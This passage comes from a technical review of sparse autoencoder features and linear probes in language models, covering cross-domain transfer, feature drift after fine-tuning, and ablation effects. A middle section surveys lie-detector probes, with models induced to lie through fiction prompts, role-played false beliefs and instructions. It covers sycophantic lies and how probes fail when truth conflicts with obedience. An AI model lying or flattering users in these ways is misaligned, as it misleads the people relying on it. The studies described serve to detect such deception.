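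Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, had up to ten rounds to write counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features. One kind was non-reasoning text that activated the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opened with "Okay, the biggest issue". The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that kept the meaning but reduced the feature's activation to less than a twentieth of its maximum. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

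This is a very strict test, and it would help to know how many uncontroversial features would pass it. The Arabic-script feature, for instance, was inactive on some Arabic prefixes. Ma and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out reasoning spread over many features, or features that combine a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning.

They offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour cues. Suppose that every reasoning passage adds a vector of length 3 along one fixed direction, for a recurring word, and another vector of length 3 for everything that varies between passages. If the second vector is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, it has a component of only 0.3 along each. Suppose also that a basic SAE has decoder directions that match all 101 directions exactly, and that its feature activations minimise its training objective. The sparsity penalty, with weight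 λ, reduces every component by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. With λ = 1, the cue keeps an activation of 2.5 and the other 100 activations are all zero, even though the two vectors have the same length. The calculation explains why a repeated word is easier for SAEs to capture, but it doesn't prove that they miss reasoning, because a trained SAE could learn a direction for any combination of these directions that recurs often enough.

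A feature that detects "let us" will probably transfer well to any domain where people write solutions in that style and fail where they reason in other words. Testing it only on more mathematics solutions would not reveal this failure.

### Fine-tuning changes when features are active

Public SAEs are often trained on a base model, but researchers want to study its chat version. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether such SAEs work on chat models, using six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. By one measure they do, since SAEs trained on the base models and web text left only about 7 to 8 percent more variance unexplained when applied to chat models and chat text. Most of the increase came from the change of text.

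Good reconstruction didn't mean that the same features were active. Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through each base model and its chat version, and selected the 13 to 17 percent of tokens where the two models' activations differed most. They then divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. The ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5, which means that roughly 20 to 65 of the 100 features each SAE kept active were the same in both models.

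They call this change feature drift and argue that fine-tuning mostly changes how the model uses existing features. The drift is smaller on average than it is on the chosen tokens, and some of it may come from features near the TopK cutoff. But a feature's label describes the text that activated it in the base model, and on these tokens the label could poorly describe what activates the feature in the chat model.

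The drift was also large on harmful requests to Gemma-2-2B. Only 5 of the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model were among the top 64 in the base model, so someone who picked refusal features using the base model would have chosen mostly the wrong ones. The two models received differently formatted prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

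### The case for shared features

These results suggest that features depend heavily on the data, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that many of them are stable. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of directions, called atoms, of which only a few are present in any one text. They then prove that a large enough SAE with suitable sparsity recovers the most common atoms in its training data. An atom that is present in a share p of the texts is certain to be recovered if

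p ≥ C × T(m)

where m is the number of features in the SAE, T(m) is the sum of the shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant.

Suppose that C × T(m) is 1 percent for both chat logs and web text, and that a refusal atom is present in 2 percent of chats and 0.01 percent of web pages. The theorem would guarantee that the atom appears in the chat SAE, but not in the web SAE. The theory is therefore compatible with the Qwen result, but it also predicts that SAEs trained on different data will share the atoms that are common in both datasets.

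Peng and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on different text learn the same features. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, usually for search, and trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. They counted two features as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. Between 26 and 59 percent of features matched across pairs of SAEs. For comparison, they ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Usually about 1 percent of those directions matched, and at most 15 percent, so similarity between the collections alone doesn't explain the overlap in SAE features.

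The theory also predicts that a larger dictionary keeps the common features of a smaller one, and about 70 percent of the features in an SAE of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE up to 131,072. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and then returned. For example, a medium-sized SAE had separate features for prefixes such as "ab" and "ap" but no good one for "a" in general, while the largest SAE had all of them. The gap closed when the smaller SAEs could keep as many features active as the largest one. If this also holds for answerability, a larger SAE that allows more active features might contain the general feature that the SQuAD search didn't find.

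Only two pairs of collections were designed to have no datasets in common, so shared text probably helped features match in some of the others. A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard for ablation. Even if two features with that cosine were always active together and equally strongly, the mismatch between the vectors they add would be 0.6 by the formula from the comparison of SAE seeds, which allowed at most 0.25. The results may not hold for the residual stream, because an embedding model has one vector per text, while the residual stream has one at every token and carries information for predicting the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

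### Do probes transfer any better?

Outside SQuAD, the answerability probes were no more reliable than the features, but probes for lying seem to transfer perfectly between subjects. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to distinguish lies from honest answers, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Each probe trained on one subject had an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two.

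However, every lie followed a prompt that began a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected the fiction game would also have scored 1.0, as Nyoma acknowledges. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, which is consistent with a probe that responds to the prompt's wording. In a separate test that changed both the model and the way of eliciting lies, the average was 0.821, so the prompt template may not explain all of the probe's performance.

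Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested the template explanation directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions either as a normal assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the first version, the system prompt alone revealed which answers were false. In the second version, they placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed which was false.

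In a further test, they made truth conflict with obedience. The model had to put its answer in square brackets, for example, and the right answer came in round ones. The table gives AUROC for four earlier kinds of probe and one of their own:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
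| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the first version, the four earlier probes looked equally good. On the second, two fell below chance, both trained on data in which the instructions revealed the label. The other two barely changed, but all four performed very poorly when the true answer broke an instruction. They seem to have learned partly to detect obedience, which usually coincides with truth in a model trained to be honest.

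The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid this problem. Its perfect score on the obedience test isn't surprising, since its training data included false answers that followed instructions. Its 0.976 on the characters' answers is better evidence of transfer because the training data contained no such characters. Some of the apparent failures depend on how the study defines a lie. It counts a flat-earther's sincere claim as a lie because the normal assistant would deny it, so a probe that tracked the character's beliefs would score badly.

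Probes can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of lie. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), only a probe trained on the Liars' Bench benchmark detected the lies in that benchmark's dataset of questions about hazardous knowledge.

The model may have a general direction for truth despite failures like these. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well among the five but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including sycophancy, so a general direction existed that training on one domain at a time hadn't found. Choosing SAE features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions on several datasets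 at once might similarly find features that transfer.

Ying and colleagues also explain why comparing directions can be misleading. The ordinary cosine gives every coordinate the same importance, even if the activations hardly vary along some of them. They replaced it with

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

where w_A and w_B are the probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite, but their scores have a correlation of 0.998.

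Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. Computing it requires a probe trained on the new domain, so it is more useful for explaining a failed transfer than for predicting one. Still, the result suggests that the low cosines among Heindrich and colleagues' features are weak evidence that those features detect different things.

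Transfer may also fail, for both probes and SAEs, because the new domain combines familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways. Suppose that in the training data concepts 1 and 3 each occur only with concept 2, never with each other. A probe for concept 1 could subtract the strength of concept 3 from the strength of concept 1 and still be right on every training example. It would then score zero on a text that contains concepts 1 and 3 equally strongly.

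Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested such new combinations on artificial data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. Both linear probes and SAEs did much worse on them. A method given the true directions, which searched for the best sparse combination separately for each input, was about 97 percent accurate, so the information was still there. Running the same search with an SAE's learned directions hardly helped, so the main problem was the decoder directions rather than the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on natural text because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts.

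Even a direction that detects a concept in every domain may have little effect on the model's answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions and measured the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by an average of 0.05, while the general truth direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the general direction also carried information about sycophancy, which may have interfered on factual questions.

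## Does removing a feature have the same effect in different contexts?

Removing a feature can change the model's answers in one domain and hardly affect them in another, even if the feature detects the same concept in both. The average effect of removing the feature can't explain this difference on its own, because it combines how often the feature is active, how strongly, and how much the output depends on it.

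### Frequency, strength and sensitivity

Let p be the share of prompts on which a feature is active, a its average activation on those prompts, and g the output's sensitivity, meaning how much the right answer's logit rises per unit of activation. To a first approximation, removing the feature lowers that logit by an average of

p × a × g

This splits the gradient estimate from attribution patching into three parts. The table applies it to an invented feature.

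| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts where the feature is active (p) | 40% | 5% |
| Activation on those prompts (a) | 5 | 5 |
| Sensitivity, in logits per unit (g) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Average loss on prompts where it is active | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Average loss on all prompts | 0.4 | 0.005 |

The average loss is 80 times as large in A as in B because the feature is active 8 times as often in A and the output is 10 times as sensitive to it there. Activation strength doesn't contribute to the difference, since it is 5 in both domains. The loss in B would rise only to 0.04 if the feature were active as often as in A, or to 0.05 if the output were as sensitive to it as in A.

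Testing only prompts where the feature is active gives a tenfold difference, while averaging over all prompts gives an eightyfold difference. Both figures are correct, but the second also reflects how often the feature is active. A low p means that the feature fails to activate on the concept in B or that the concept is rare there. A low g means that the output barely depends on the feature even when it is active, perhaps because other features already supply enough of the same information.

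The sensitivity g is an average, so it can hide large effects. If the sensitivity is 0.2 on half of the active prompts and −0.2 on the other half, the formula gives an average loss of zero, even though every removal moves the right answer's logit by 1. When activation and sensitivity vary together, the formula also needs the correction that Guo and colleagues derived.

### Languages as domains

Separating the factors changes what the language experiments show. In *LangFIR*, removing a language's features raised the loss substantially only on that language. But the top feature for each language was also close to zero on text in the others, so there was little to remove, and the result is weak evidence about sensitivity. The exception, English, may have a similar explanation. Its top feature had an average activation near zero even on English text. (The edit projected out whole directions,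 so it could also remove a little where the features were inactive.)

The same question applies to Munigety's name features. Removing one had almost no effect on prompts where its name wasn't the answer, but the feature was also much less active on those prompts.

When two languages share a feature, removing it can affect both. Deng and colleagues found that in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. They use this overlap to explain why removing the French features sometimes raised the loss on Spanish text considerably, while the loss on Japanese text hardly changed.

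They also found that how strongly a feature activates depends on the surrounding text. French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish feature more strongly at the end of a Spanish sentence than on their own, though still less strongly than Spanish nouns did. Ablating the feature would therefore change the model's activations for the same word more in some sentences than in others.

One way to isolate sensitivity is to make the same edit everywhere, whether or not the feature is active. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.2 1B in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. In SAEs trained on the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, they found 540 features, each specific to one of 15 languages. At every token, they subtracted a fixed multiple of each feature's maximum activation, for many features and layers at once. Perplexity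 rose mainly in the language whose features were edited.

Differences in how often or how strongly the features activate can't explain this result, because the edit was the same size in every language. Subtracting a feature that is already absent also pushes activations towards unusual values, so one might expect the edit to do more damage in the other languages. The model therefore seems to depend on these features more when it processes their own language.

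Adding the features instead of subtracting them had little effect on the target language but could affect other languages. The effect of an edit can therefore depend on its direction and on how active the features already are, so steering results in one language may not reliably predict what ablation does in that language.

### Comparing effects on the whole output

The three factors describe a removal's effect on one chosen logit. But two removals can lower the right answer's logit by the same amount and change the other logits in very different ways. Hoang and colleagues, whose joint ablations had shown that small feature sets can matter a great deal to a task, developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to study these differences.

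For each feature, they take up to 64 prompts on which it is active. They run the rest of Gemma-2-2B twice on each prompt, starting from the SAE's reconstruction with the feature and then without it. Subtracting the first set of logits from the second gives a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. They scale these vectors to length 1, which removes differences in the size of the effect, and call them v_1 to v_n. The main score is the average cosine similarity between pairs:

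C = Σ v_i·v_k / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ k

A score of 1 means that every removal changed the logits in the same proportions. Hoang and colleagues say a feature has one consistent direction only if it scores at least 0.80.

Ablation always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction. If the later layers applied the same linear function on every prompt, C would be 1. A lower score therefore means the later layers turn edits along the same direction into different changes on different prompts.

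Effects can be organised and still have a low score. If half of them point one way and half point the opposite way, C is close to zero even though they all lie on one line. FEGA therefore also looks for a single line, a few distinct clusters, and a subspace of two, three, four or eight dimensions that accounts for at least 90 percent of the vectors' squared length. Finally, it checks whether the effects have an average direction and deviate from it mostly within a few dimensions.

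### Why a copying feature has no fixed direction

Hoang and colleagues compare two roles a feature can have. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature is tied to an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as finding an earlier phrase and copying the word that followed it.

A copying feature can support the right answer equally on every prompt and still have a C of 0. Such a feature promotes "apple" when the earlier word was "apple" and "car" when it was "car". Suppose that removing it lowers the right word's logit by 1 and changes nothing else. If the right words on three prompts are "apple", "car" and "tree", the effects on those three logits are (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1). Every pair is perpendicular, so C is 0, and the effects for a thousand different words would span a thousand dimensions.

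One decoder direction could have all these effects if, for example, it made later attention heads copy whichever word was at the earlier position in the prompt.

The score would be higher if every removal also had a shared effect, such as making punctuation more likely. If this shared change has length s and is perpendicular to the word-specific changes, which have length 1, then C = s²/(s² + 1). For a copying feature to reach 0.80, the shared change would have to be twice as long as the word-specific change (s = 2).

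### What the effects looked like

The pointer-like features came from the same four tasks as the joint ablations. For value-like features, Hoang and colleagues used prompts about cities and their countries. They trained a mask to find a small set of features that could be copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, so that the model gave the country as "Japan" but its answers about other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, stayed the same.

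| Result | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features selected | 239 | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Too little evidence | 0 | 5,185 | 1,661 | 1,904 |
| No clear shape | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Some low-dimensional structure | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| One consistent direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
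| Opposite directions or several clusters | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |

(The 239 counts a feature once for each task it was selected for, so the number of distinct features is smaller.)

There was too little evidence to classify between 40 and 59 percent of the value-like features, mostly because fewer than eight prompts showed a measurable effect. Of the rest, 14.0 percent had some low-dimensional structure in the ReLU SAE, 36.3 percent in the TopK SAE and 30.3 percent in the Matryoshka SAE. Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features had any such structure. A large share of both groups had no clear shape, meaning they neither passed any of the tests for structure nor met the criteria for a diffuse effect.

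Consistent directions were rare in both groups, at about 0.2 percent of the value-like features with enough evidence and 1.3 percent of the pointer-like ones. That difference means little because there were only three pointer-like cases, but the results give no reason to expect a fact feature to have one fixed effect on the output. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might promote other countries on one prompt and words related to another language on the next, depending on the phrasing.

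The gap in low-dimensional structure is hard to interpret, partly because the test is easy to pass with few prompts. Eight vectors span at most eight dimensions, so eight unrelated effects would meet all of the published thresholds for an eight-dimensional subspace, while 64 unrelated effects would fail. How much this inflates the value-like figures depends on how many of those features had only about eight usable prompts. Hoang and colleagues do treat labels based on fewer than 32 prompts as exploratory.

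The prompts also differ in how varied their right answers are. A feature for France is probably active mostly on prompts about French cities, which all have the same right answer, while the answers in the copying task are random words. Some of the extra structure may therefore come from less varied prompts. A fairer comparison would use the same number of prompts for every feature and match the variety of right answers.

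Even so, the pointer-like results are a good reason not to use one fixed vector to steer copying towards a particular word. Removing a copying feature could still lower the right answer's logit by the same amount every time, so these results aren't evidence that removal has an unreliable effect on copying.

### Tests that remove the same features in several domains

FEGA compares prompts within one task. A direct test across domains would involve choosing features in one domain, removing them in others and measuring the model's answers. Very few experiments do this apart from the language studies, which mostly chose features because they were inactive in other languages.

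The clearest example is *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after training that rewarded it for solving maths problems. The researchers selected features that met four criteria, including being active on difficult maths prompts but not on trivial ones, and becoming more active on four maths benchmarks with training. They then subtracted these features wherever they were active.

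Removing a set of arithmetic features lowered accuracy from 35.8 to 24.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 20.8 to 11.7 percent on the harder MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Outside maths, removing the arithmetic set lowered accuracy by 2 points on MMLU and left it almost unchanged on science questions and logical deduction puzzles.

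The puzzles are the most informative comparison because the arithmetic features were also active on them. Complete inactivity therefore can't explain the lack of an effect, and low sensitivity is a plausible explanation. However, the features may have been active less often or less strongly than on maths, and Du and colleagues don't break the effect down by how often or how strongly they were active. The model's accuracy on the puzzles before the ablation also matters, because a model that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose.

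The size of the effect on maths is also uncertain. Du and colleagues report a loss on GSM8K of 30 points in their comparison across subjects, but 34 to 37 points in their comparison across training methods. A score of 35.8 percent can't fall by 37 points, so these figures can't all come from the same setup. The paper mentions a second, more permissive evaluation, which may explain the difference. The ablations were inconclusive in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the clear result comes from one small model.

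A small study on the forum LessWrong, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, removed "specialist" features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. Each of these features was active mainly on one kind of text, such as Spanish, Python code or maths written in symbols. The study zeroed each one at four layers and counted how often the model's top predicted token changed.

The highest flip rates were about 58 percent, for German in GPT-2 at layer 10, and about 91 percent, for Spanish in Gemma at layer 37. The rate for formal English was at or near zero at every layer. Each language had only 12 prompts, so the two highest rates correspond to about 7 and 11 prompts, and they are the largest of many results. Across both models, only 7 of the 64 non-maths combinations of text type and layer showed an effect by the study's count.

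These rates show that the effect of removing a specialist varies a lot, but they compare different features, each on its own kind of text. The study also tested specialists on other domains, such as Python features on maths prompts, as controls for noise. It drew no conclusions about how far any one feature's effect extends.

Grammar gives a more hopeful example. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained probes for concepts such as number, gender and tense in up to 23 languages. They then used gradients to find the SAE features that most influenced each probe. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

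In Llama-3-8B, ablating all the features that mattered in at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61 percent, and ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64 percent. The probes therefore relied heavily on a small group of features across languages, even though the SAEs had learned mostly from English text. But the ablations measured probe accuracy, not the model's own predictions, and the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on those same probes. The researchers also steered the features during translation. This is better evidence that the features can affect the output in several languages, but it doesn't show that the model needs them.

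Unlearning tests routinely measure effects outside the target domain. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* reported that intervening on individual biology features had minimal side effects outside biology. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, uses a similar procedure. It discards features that are active too often on Wikipedia text, then chooses those active most often on a collection of hazardous biology texts. After intervening on them, it measures the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and on unrelated subjects such as US history and geography.

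Using two datasets is a good model for cross-domain tests, but the results can't show how often features have effects in both domains. The procedure is designed to favour features that are rarely active outside biology, and its final score counts only interventions that leave performance on the other subjects almost intact. It also sets the activations to negative values instead of zero, as the earlier unlearning study did.

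A more direct test would take little extra work. Hoang and colleagues could remove only the four TopK features that sequence copying and Word Content share, and measure the effect on each of their four tasks. This would show whether those features matter equally in every task.

### Designing a better test

In a better experiment, the experimenter would choose features using prompts from domain A, then ablate them on new prompts from both A and B, keeping the SAE, layer, token positions and type of ablation the same. They would also repeat the test with features chosen in B, because a feature chosen in A might be general while the best feature in B is specific to B.

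Ablating the same features can reduce accuracy more in one domain than in another because the model relies on them more there, or because it was less confident in its answers before the ablation. The comparison therefore needs a model that performs well in both domains before the ablation, but isn't so confident that a small change can't affect its answers. Reporting the change in a logit difference alongside accuracy would help to separate the two explanations.

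For each domain, researchers should report how often each feature is active, its average activation when active, and the effect of removing it on only the prompts where it is active. They could also subtract the same fixed amount in both domains, as Andrylie and colleagues did, but only on prompts where the feature is active. Any remaining difference between domains would then come from how the output responds to the edit.

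Measuring the effect of removing a rare feature takes many prompts. In the invented example, the feature would be active on only about 10 of 200 prompts from domain B. If the effect on those prompts had a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the standard error of their average would be 0.16, larger than the effect of 0.1 the experimenter is trying to detect. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would take 400 active prompts, or about 8,000 prompts in total. The experimenter could instead search for prompts that activate the feature, as long as they estimate its frequency from a separate random sample.

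The control features should be about as active as the features being studied in the domain where they are tested. A control matched only in A may be inactive in B, in which case removing it there would do nothing. The experiment also needs a set of features whose removal is known to affect answers in B. If removing those has no effect either, the test in B is probably not working.

Removing a feature may have no effect in context B because other features also carry the concept there. Before concluding that the concept doesn't matter in B, the experimenter should use prompts from B to search for features that carry it, then remove all the ones they find together.
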